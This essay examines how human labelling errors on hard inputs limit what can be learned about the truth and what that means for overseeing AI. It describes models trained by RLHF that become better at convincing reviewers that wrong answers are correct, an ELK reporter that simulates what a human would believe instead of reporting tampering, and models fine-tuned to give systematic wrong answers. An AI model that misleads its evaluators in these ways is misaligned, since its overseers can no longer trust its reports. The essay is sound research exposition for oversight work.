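*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) bounds a classifier's error rate when some cases have no label. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. The paper first bounds the probability of each true class given the input, then uses those bounds to calculate bounds on the error rate.

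All these calculations treat η̃(x) as known. In a finite sample, Horowitz and Manski replace it with the observed frequency, which adds sampling error to both ends of the interval. If reviewers accept 70 of 100 answers and ρ = 0.2, each end has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. Extending both ends by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.51 to 0.99. With 10,000 answers and the same acceptance rate, the interval is 0.61 to 0.89. With unlimited data, it shrinks to the identified set, 0.625 to 0.875.

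In 2004, Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed that a shorter interval can cover the true value with 95% probability. When the identified set is wide compared with the sampling error, the true value can't be close to both ends, so extending each end by about 1.645 standard errors is enough. With 100 answers, this interval runs from 0.53 to 0.97.

### What a random verified sample measures

The cap can't be estimated from noisy labels, but error rates can be measured directly using verified labels. In double sampling, every case has a cheap, fallible label and some also have an accurate one. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues point out that this requires an infallible classifier, which may be too expensive or may not exist. They instead use Bayesian prior distributions to supply the missing information. A prior gives a definite answer, but if it favours the wrong explanation, noisy labels alone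 can't correct it.

Suppose experts can establish the truth and check a random sample. To estimate an error rate p to within ±h with 95% confidence, they need about

p(1 − p)(1.96/h)²

verified labels. For an error rate of 30% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 0.21 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 900. A margin of 10 points takes only 81, but a margin of 1 point takes about 8,070.

Estimating ρ₋ requires 900 wrong answers, and the experts don't know in advance which answers are wrong. If 40% of all answers are wrong, they have to check about 2,250 to find 900 wrong ones. Separate estimates for ten groups, such as ten subjects, would take about 22,500 checks if each group had the same share of wrong answers. To estimate the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the experts can sample from the accepted answers alone, so every check contributes to the estimate.

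The result is an average for the group, which may include persuasive and clumsy wrong answers with very different flip rates. It can be used to correct the group's share of correct answers, but not to choose a cap for distilling individual inputs.

### Combining verified and noisy labels

The share of correct answers in a group can be estimated from the verified sample alone, but the noisy labels make the estimate more precise. Suppose reviewers accept 70% of 10,000 answers and experts check a random 500. Of these 500, reviewers had accepted 350, of which 270 are correct, and had rejected 150, of which 30 are correct. Applying these proportions to all the answers gives

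0.7 × 270/350 + 0.3 × 30/150 = 0.60.

This calculation is the same as the one with confidence scores, except that it uses measured accuracy instead of the reviewers' own claims. Because the sample is random, the estimate converges to the true share as both samples grow, no matter how the flip rates vary within the group.

The noisy labels help more when the reviewers are more accurate. An estimate from the verified sample alone would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Adding the noisy labels reduces it to 1.9, about the same as checking 690 answers instead of 500. If reviewers had misjudged only 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the standard error would be 1.1 points, about the same as checking 2,100 answers.

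With a very large noisy sample, combining the two multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between true and noisy labels. In the example, r² is 0.29, so even unlimited noisy labels remove less than a third of the variance. Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea, with a model's predictions in place of reviewers' labels.

A learner can also use the verified sample to correct a classifier's measured loss. It calculates the average loss on all the noisy labels, then adds the verified sample's average loss on true labels minus its average loss on noisy labels. This works well for comparing a few fixed classifiers. It is less reliable for training a large network, which can fit the 500 verified labels almost exactly and make the correction misleading.

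### The overlap requirement

Verified labels must cover every kind of input that the learner wants to draw conclusions about. If experts check a random share of the answers with record x, however small, enough data will reveal η(x). If they check none of them, the bounds at x stay the same no matter how many other answers they check, because the general model does not connect flip rates at different inputs.

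Suppose experts check only the 60% of answers that are easy to check, and find that 90% of these are correct. The overall share of correct answers is then 54% if all the unchecked answers are wrong and 94% if they are all correct. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the general result for an average rating on a scale from 1 to M when any ratings may be missing. The width of the sharp bounds is M − 1 times the missing share. For a yes-or-no label, the width equals the missing share, which is 40 percentage points here.

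Learning about the hard answers requires an assumption that links their flip rates to those of the easy answers. Suppose the experts measure ρ₊ = 0.05 and ρ₋ = 0.15 on easy answers, and reviewers accept 70% of the hard answers. The table shows what different assumptions imply about the hard answers.

| Assumed flip rates on hard answers | Share of hard answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| No link to the easy answers | 0 to 1 |
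| The same as on easy answers | 0.69 |
| At least as high as on easy answers | 0 to 1 |
| At most twice as high | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Between one and two times as high | 0.62 to 0.73 |
| At most four times as high | 0.25 to 0.88 |

The most plausible assumption may be that reviewers make at least as many mistakes on hard answers as on easy ones, but it doesn't narrow the bounds on its own. The learner also needs an upper limit on the error rates, which the experts' checks of easy answers can't provide.

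Overlap can also fail within a group if experts choose which answers to check. They might avoid the longest proofs or check only answers on which reviewers disagreed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* narrows the resulting bounds by comparing people who make different choices. Suppose answers are split randomly between two experts. The first checks 60% of the answers assigned to her and finds that 45% of all those assigned to her are correct and 15% are wrong. The unchecked 40% could be all wrong or all correct, so the true share of correct answers is between 45% and 85%. The second checks 50% and finds that 20% of all those assigned to him are correct and 30% are wrong, so the share is between 20% and 70%. Random assignment makes the true share the same for both experts, so it is between 45% and 70%.

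A random sample is not enough if the experts can't settle every case in it. Suppose they receive 1,000 random answers, find 540 correct and 360 wrong, and can't decide on the other 100. Leaving out the undecided answers gives an estimate of 60%, but the share of correct answers in the sample could be from 54% to 64%. If the undecided answers are all of one kind, such as long proofs that no available expert can follow, the verified sample doesn't narrow the bounds for that kind of answer.

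## Whether human mistakes on hard inputs meet the conditions

Labelling errors are difficulty-correlated if people make them more often on inputs they find harder to judge. This difficulty depends on the labeller, unlike in the model of Menon and colleagues, where only inputs with η(x) near one half are hard. But the answers that experts cannot settle are often ones that ordinary reviewers misjudge too.

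Most human labelling probably has some errors that depend on the input. Whether the true labels can still be recovered depends on what people do when they can't tell which label is correct.

### Guessing, leaning and being reliably wrong

People who can't tell which label is correct may guess. The label is then independent of the truth, as on the confusing inputs in Wang and colleagues' model, and the flip rates add up to 1. This holds even when the guesses favour one label. For example, reviewers who accept 70% of everything they don't understand have ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.7.

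People may instead still partly tell correct answers from wrong ones but lean towards one class. For example, reviewers who approve any work they find no fault in will have a high ρ₋ and a low ρ₊. Or people may be reliably wrong because the hard wrong answers look better than the hard correct ones, in which case the flip rates add up to more than 1. The table gives an example of each pattern for 100 hard correct answers and 100 hard wrong ones.

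| Pattern | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Sum | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Leaning towards "correct" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 80 | 70 |
| Reliably wrong | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 30 | 70 |

People who lean towards accepting answers and people who are reliably wrong both tend to accept wrong answers, so a study that measures only how often people accept wrong answers can't distinguish the two patterns. If each answer is definitely right or wrong, only one flip rate applies to it, so these patterns describe groups of answers rather than single answers.

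### How people judge work they struggle to check

In their RLHF experiment, Wen and colleagues measured reviewers' overall error rates and how often reviewers accepted wrong answers. For the questions about long passages, they trained the model in two ways, one with a reward modelled on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other with a reward modelled on the general preferences of chatbot users. All figures are percentages.

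| Task and reward | All verdicts wrong, before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, similar verdicts | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. On programs, the reviewers spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. The experiment dates from 2024 and used models with about 7 billion parameters, so its exact rates may not apply to current models.

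Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people deciding whether to believe a model. They gave 192 online participants four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and were right 55% of the time, close to guessing. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023, knowing that it was usually right. For each person, the model's answer was right on three questions and wrong on one.

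On questions the model got wrong, talking to it moved participants from near-guessing to leaning towards the wrong answer. They ended up with the correct answer on only 72 of these 192 questions, and in 20 of those 72 cases the model had itself supported the correct answer during the conversation. Counting the other 120 cases as acceptance of the model's answer gives ρ₋ = 0.625. The participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right, so ρ₊ was about 0.18.

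Experts can show the same bias. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If we count every rating they did not object to as accepted, ρ₋ is 0.56 and ρ₊ is 0.10. These rates might not hold for the system's own mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones.

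### The conditions on the flip rates

The next table shows how each pattern affects the conditions from earlier sections. It assumes that people make few errors on the easy inputs.

| Condition | Guessing | Leaning | Reliably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flip rates | fails | fails | fails |
| Flip rates add up to less than 1 | fails | holds | fails |
| Equal flip rates below one half | fails | fails | fails |
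| Anchor points | can hold | can hold | can hold |
| Mutual irreducibility | can hold | can hold | can hold |
| Independent labellers, hard inputs alone | holds if people guess separately | fails if the lean has a shared, varying cause | fails if a shared, varying cue misleads people |
| Accurate confidence | holds if people report that they are guessing | fails if they don't allow for the lean | fails if they trust their verdicts |

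The assumption of constant flip rates fails under all three patterns because people make more errors on hard inputs than on easy ones. The tests on photographs already showed this for ordinary annotators. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the planted false positives but 40% of the planted false negatives. They wrongly revised correct ratings on only 19% of the 80 items.

Liu (2021) suggests in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* that flip rates could also be higher on rare inputs because people find them hard to recognise, but does not measure this. The paper proves that correcting the loss for label noise usually helps on common inputs, but on rare ones has a non-negligible chance of doing worse than memorising the noisy labels. Even a learner with the right flip rates may therefore gain little on rare inputs.

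The assumption that the flip rates add up to less than 1 is better supported, at least on average. The sum is about 0.8 for Recchia's participants and 0.66 for the experts who checked the video ratings. But people can still be reliably wrong on some groups of inputs even when the average is below 1.

In one of the RLHF tests, even the average sum of the two flip rates may have exceeded 1. If half of the trained model's answers to the passage questions were correct and reviewers accepted 65.1% of the wrong ones, they must have rejected 51.9% of the correct ones to reach their overall error rate of 58.5%. The flip rates then add up to 1.17. The sum stays above 1 as long as more than about 22% of the answers were correct. This calculation is rough because the 65.1% covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and because the researchers counted reviewers who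 were exactly undecided as rejecting the answer.

Equal flip rates would preserve the more probable class, but people who check a model's work seem to miss errors far more often than they reject correct work. At the video experts' rates, the threshold on the noisy posterior is (1 + 0.56 − 0.10)/2 = 0.73. Most ratings that 70% of such experts accept would therefore be wrong.

### Anchor points among the easy answers

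Anchor points and mutual irreducibility are conditions on the true classes, so labellers' mistakes can't violate them. Every program that fails its tests is an anchor point for the negative class, however many reviewers think it is correct. A learner might therefore seem able to find the flip rates from easy answers and correct the labels on hard ones.

In this example, reviewers label 1,000 answers, half of which are correct. They mislabel 5% of the easy answers. On the hard ones, they are biased towards "correct" at the rates in the first table. The last row shows the result of applying the correction for class-conditional noise.

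| | Easy wrong | Easy correct | Hard wrong | Hard correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted | 15 | 285 | 140 | 160 |
| Noisy posterior η̃(x) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| True η(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected estimate | 0 | 1 | **0.72** | 0.83 |

The lowest and highest acceptance rates are 0.05 and 0.95, so the learner takes both flip rates to be 0.05. For the hard wrong answers, it calculates

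(0.70 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.72,

although the true value is 0. The correction has made the estimate slightly worse than the uncorrected 0.70. Over all the answers, the learner estimates that 61% are correct, when only 50% are.

In this example all the answers are anchor points, and the two classes are mutually irreducible because they don't overlap at all. The premise that fails is constant error rates. The method of Blanchard and colleagues needs the accepted answers to be a mixture of the true distributions P₁ and P₀. With flip rates that vary, the distribution of accepted answers is instead proportional to

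(1 − ρ₊(x)) P(Y = +1) P₁(x) + ρ₋(x) P(Y = −1) P₀(x).

If ρ₋ is constant, the second term is a multiple of P₀, so the wrong answers that reviewers accept are a representative sample of all wrong answers. Here 60% of all wrong answers are easy, but only about 10% of the accepted ones are (15 of 155). The accepted answers are still a mixture of correct and wrong ones, but the wrong ones don't have the distribution P₀. The smallest ratio between the two observed distributions therefore doesn't give the contamination share. It implies that 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, but the actual share is 26%.

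With enough repeated labels, a learner who knows that the truth is settled could notice the problem, because there are four acceptance rates instead of two. But the learner still couldn't tell whether the answers with an acceptance rate of 0.70 are correct or wrong.

One possible fix is to apply the method to the hard answers separately. Their lowest and highest acceptance rates are 0.70 and 0.80, which give ρ₋ = 0.70 and ρ₊ = 0.20. The correction then returns 0 for the wrong answers and 1 for the correct ones. So difficulty-correlated errors do not rule out recovery if the learner can sort inputs by difficulty, the flip rates are constant within each group, and each group has its own anchor points.

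These requirements are demanding. If some easy correct answers end up in the hard group, its highest acceptance rate becomes 0.95, and the estimate for hard correct answers falls from 1 to (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4. The repair also fails under the other two patterns. When people guess, both kinds of hard answer have the same acceptance rate, so the repair cannot tell them apart. When people are reliably wrong, the hard wrong answers have the higher acceptance rate, and the learner swaps the two class labels.

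Sorting answers by difficulty is itself a problem. Reviewers may disagree about an answer they know is hard, but a persuasive wrong answer can seem easy to all of them.

### Independence and calibrated confidence

If the learner pools easy and hard answers, any of the three patterns breaks the independence that the three-label theorem needs, because reviewers agree more on the easy answers. The programming test of Wen and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. If two reviewers' verdicts are independent given whether a program is correct, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. The verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth, so independence would give a correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers. The measured correlation between reviewers was 0.63, higher even than their correlation with the truth.

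Differences in difficulty could explain some of this, but the reviewers also shared a method. In a pilot study, they often relied on a few simple tests (2.4 per program on average), and some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test a reviewer wrote. Those tests acted as a shared cue, like the one in the earlier example of three annotators.

Fact-checkers' errors also cluster on particular sentences. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, based on about 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If every sentence had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

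Confidence scores would make up for varying flip rates if they were accurate at every input. To give accurate scores, people who are reliably wrong would have to doubt verdicts they find convincing. After the model was trained with RLHF, reviewers of the passage questions marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Reviewers of programs made most of their additional mistakes with 75% confidence. These figures are only rough evidence on calibration, because the payment scheme discouraged reviewers from reporting 50%.

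Confidence that is accurate on average is also not enough to recover the truth about individual answers. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and reviewers accept all its answers with 75% confidence. Their scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but the formula for confidence scores gives correct and wrong answers the same clean posterior of 0.75. Reviewers would have to be more confident in the correct answers than in the wrong ones.

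Experts have some of this ability. The video experts rated how much they agreed with each AI rating, and they agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Graded judgements can therefore help a learner rank answers even when it can't treat them as probabilities.

### Errors that time and tools can reduce

Many mistakes on hard inputs may be closer to guessing, which makes the corrected estimate less wrong. In the easy-anchor example, if reviewers had accepted half of the hard wrong answers, the correction would have returned (0.50 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.5. That is still wrong, but it at least indicates that the labels don't establish whether the answers are correct.

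The fact-checking averages fit this view, but they also fit one in which people are usually wrong on some sentences. If people guessed on 37% of the sentences and were right 90% of the time on the rest, single ratings would be right about 75% of the time and a majority of five about 81%. The averages would be almost the same if people were right only 20% of the time on a fifth of the sentences and 89% of the time on the rest. Distinguishing the two explanations would take many more ratings of each sentence.

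Other results from Jain and colleagues give more support to the optimistic view. Among 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure, people working alone were right 61.5% of the time on those the AI got wrong, so on average what misled the AI did not reliably mislead them. The researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so some of the recorded errors were admissions of doubt. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, which the researchers attribute to practice.

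Some kinds of help can also reduce errors. On the same 280 sentences, showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters where it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence alone no longer helped, and assistance that included the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A flip rate measured at one stage of training, or with one interface, may therefore not apply to another.

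Breaking a task into small steps may help more. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) had people check 720 small judgements by automatic graders of web-search answers. A second check found that these people had made 27 mistakes, or just under 4%. It covered only judgements where the person and the grader disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake that both made.

Some errors are oversights that people recognise once someone points them out. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 research papers and found an average of 68.3% of the claims in a combined list. They later saw an AI system's findings that were missing from the human reports, and accepted 84.6% after checking the evidence. Part of that acceptance could be deference to the system, since the students themselves judged whether it was right.

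More time does not always help. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions for about 20 minutes each after seeing answers from GPT-4. They finished with 74% accuracy, or 73% if they had also seen GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. Accepting the model's answers would have given 75%. Research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. In the first experiment, showing people arguments for both options improved accuracy where the model was wrong but did not significantly improve it overall.

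Lowering the average error rate is also not enough for recovery, because majority votes still fail on answers where the flip rate is above one half. An average error rate of 20% could mean 5% on four fifths of the answers and 80% on the remaining fifth. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimisation makes this unevenness more likely, because the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

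*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to tolerate some systematic mistakes in debate, where AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge settles specific points. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without specifying which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, so the claim succeeds only if its argument still holds with those answers changed.

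The share of questions people get wrong depends on where the questions come from. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but half of the questions in a debate come from that 1%, they will be wrong on at least half of the debate's questions. In the comments under the post, one reader asks how to measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. A reply suggests comparing people's answers with those of teams that have more time and expertise. This can reveal the mistakes those teams avoid, but not the ones they also make.

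## When a model learns to predict the supervisor instead of the truth

A model trained on people's answers can learn their mistakes too, even if it has the information to avoid them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose results look good to them. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, and might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but to predict it correctly the predictor must somehow represent the fake in its internal state.

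The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to be confident. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the state represents a fake on the pedestal, the answer is "no".
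- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. If the fake is convincing, the answer is "yes".

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Let x be the actions and the footage, Y be +1 if the diamond is in the room, and Ỹ be a person's answer. The direct translator gives η(x) and the human simulator gives η̃(x). Training on people's answers can go wrong in two ways.

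When some training answers are wrong, a model that predicts people's answers (a simulator) can achieve a lower loss than one that reports the truth (a translator). Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training questions concern convincing fakes, and that people wrongly answer "yes" to 90 of these. A simulator that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a total cross-entropy loss of 32.5 on the 100 questions, while a translator that gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 414.6. If the two do equally well on everything else, the difference of 382 means that a learner would need prior odds of more than 2⁵⁵¹ to 1 in favour of the translator to choose it after seeing the data. With ten times as many questions of the same kind, the exponent is ten times as large.

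Random errors do less damage. If people had answered "yes" to only 10 of the 100 fakes, with no pattern to their mistakes, "no" would still be the most common answer, and a reporter that had to choose one answer would choose correctly.

In the second kind of failure, every training answer is correct because the developers left out the cases that people find hard. The translator and the simulator then fit the data equally well and give different answers only on convincing fakes. The data include no such fakes, which violates the overlap requirement. The theory of label noise does not help here because there are no wrong labels to correct.

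| | Wrong answers in the training data | Correct answers to easy questions only |
|---|---|---|
| η and η̃ on the training inputs | differ | are equal |
| Reporter with the lower loss | human simulator | neither |
| Effect of more data of the same kind | favours the simulator more strongly | none |
| Data that would help | verified labels, or known flip rates | verified labels on hard questions |
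| Relevant theory | label noise | overlap |

Christiano and colleagues consider the second failure more fundamental. They suggest several ways to reduce the first, such as penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, training an AI critic to point out how people might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. They also argue that a learner with some bias towards the translator could tolerate a few errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable.

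In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about when training produces an agent that simulates its evaluator instead of reporting the truth. In their model, the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible reward however the inputs change. The first theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. The second covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other inputs. In that case, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label the ordinary programs in the training data but miss subtle faults in other programs. The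 training data would then fit both a model that predicts the correct label and one that predicts the engineer's label.

Under the first theorem the simulator is certain, while under the second it is only possible. Neither theorem settles what happens in practice, because real training does not produce perfectly optimal agents and is not indifferent between all the rules that fit the data. The second theorem follows almost directly from assuming such indifference.

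### Labels from better-informed people

Developers could try to get correct labels for harder cases. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then report what really happened. The operator's answers are verified labels on inputs where observers make mistakes, so a reporter that simulates an observer no longer fits the training data.

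A reporter that simulates a very thorough observer could still fit the labels, because other people could understand the operator's tricks if they thought of them. It would then miss any tampering that relies on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could help the operator understand more and devise harder cases. But as long as the labels depend on what assisted people can work out, a reporter could simulate the best of those people, and it would differ from the translator only on cases that nobody can label.

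### What the theorems about labels leave out

The theorems about noisy labels do not cover which account of the truth a neural network is likely to learn. Networks have inductive biases, meaning they learn some rules more readily than others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the easiest way for a reporter to answer questions is to translate what the predictor has already computed. But the simulator may be easier to learn if the predictor's model of the world is much more complicated than a person's.

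Developers can try to change the bias by adding a penalty or a reward. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could also earn this reward. It could use the internal state as a random seed to pick a situation that a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary more without becoming more accurate.

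The predictor's internal state doesn't remove the ambiguity either. For a trained network, the state is a function of the input, so anything the reporter could calculate from the state it could in principle calculate from the input. Every η′ that is a function of the state and was possible before is still possible. But the state makes some rules much easier to learn. It may contain a simple feature that tracks whether the diamond is there, and it may also contain one that tracks whether a person would think so. To decide which feature a probe has found, a researcher needs an assumption, such as that a feature that matches the truth on easy questions also matches it on hard ones.

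Christiano and colleagues' practical advice is to train many different reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter needs to detect the tampering, but the method fails if they are all simulators.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

Experiments can show which rules networks tend to learn. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model (the student) learns a task from the labels of a smaller one (the supervisor). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. It measured how much of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels closes when the student learns from the supervisor's labels instead. In a test on photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 74.9% with true labels and 64.2% with the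 supervisor's, recovering 7.6 of 18.3 percentage points, or 41.5% of the gap.

Their main tests used models from the GPT-4 family and are now mostly of historical interest. On 22 language tasks, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer.

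The students copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On the language tasks, stopping each run when its accuracy on true labels was highest would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Larger students copied fewer errors. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions also reduced copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with open models and found gains across 21 datasets. Most of its attempts to increase those gains failed, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

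Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one test, supervisors were linear classifiers that used only some of a network's features, and students used more of them, so a student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When the errors were random instead, students became much more accurate than their labels. The researchers also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

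This is what label-noise theory predicts for a student that learns η̃. The better results on the language tasks suggest that the supervisors' errors were hard for those students to reproduce. Human errors might be easier to reproduce, particularly for models trained on large amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, and say this could be a major difference from their experiments.

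The second failure, in which all the training labels are correct, needs a different test. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but their performance on the hardest puzzles stayed about the same or fell slightly. On some language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty. These tests measure how well a skill extends to harder cases, but they don't show whether a model has learned to simulate a person, because the labels contain no human mistakes to imitate.

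### Why disagreement with the supervisor is not enough

Several theories explain how a student can outperform its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student in earlier theories has an advantage, such as greater capacity, different regularisation, or stopping training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. The paper examines whether any such advantage is necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a framework in which the student improves because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

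*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises one line of work with the bound

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

Misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. A developer can measure misfit without knowing the truth, so the bound may make it possible to estimate the student's improvement from noisy labels alone, although according to the paper, such results often assume that the student can represent the true rule.

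This assumption matters because the same labels and misfit can occur whether the student is more or less accurate than the reviewers. Suppose half of all answers are short and half are long, and reviewers accept every short answer and reject every long one. A student that must give both kinds the same score, and that minimises squared error, gives them 0.5, so the misfit is 0.25. If all the answers are correct, the student can represent the truth, and its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the reviewers. If the reviewers are right about every answer, the student can't represent the truth, and its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0 for the reviewers.

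Practical work makes a similar assumption. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers typically assume that a strong model already represents the task well, so the supervisor only has to bring out this knowledge. That assumption is plausible for many language tasks, but much less certain for questions that no person can answer reliably.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

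In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers can read the truth from a model's internal state. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

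They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Probes trained on Bob's own answers predicted the truth with an average AUC of 0.53, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 75% of this gap, reaching an AUC of just under 0.8. When the questions were no harder than those used for training, it closed 89%. The models had therefore kept a usable representation of the right answer even when they gave a wrong one.

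A probe could also have learned to predict the answer that the model is about to give. On Alice's prompts, this is also the right answer, so the training data don't determine whether the probe should follow the truth or the model's output. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer by a rule that favours earlier ones, partly because middle layers had generalised better in their tests.

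Contrast-consistent search is designed to avoid labels by finding a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1. A person's beliefs can also meet this condition, since someone who thinks the diamond is in the room will deny that it is missing. The method still needs some labels to determine which end of the feature means "true", just as a learner needs labels to name two clusters. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples and used correct labels only to determine which end meant "true", it recovered 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

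The quirky models are an easier case than the SmartVault. Their training included correct labels, and in the addition task those labels contradict Bob's rule even on easy sums. In the SmartVault, the truth and people's beliefs agree on every training example, so the labels fit both.

Later experiments use other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the model's prompt or training data, but they could discover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what it knows, instead of using an external probe. Researchers can check whether a method has found the right secret word, but when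 they use these methods on a question that nobody can answer, they have to assume that the methods still work.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model how its feedback is flawed. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, before some technical adjustments. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with the label set to zero, a value it had not seen.

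Over nine runs, false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour. The task was easier than the general problem because some of the training feedback already favoured the truth. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer was rewarded more than accepting it. The method also depends on an accurate description of the evaluator's faults, much as correcting noisy labels depends on knowing the flip rates.

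### Supervisors who see only part of what happened

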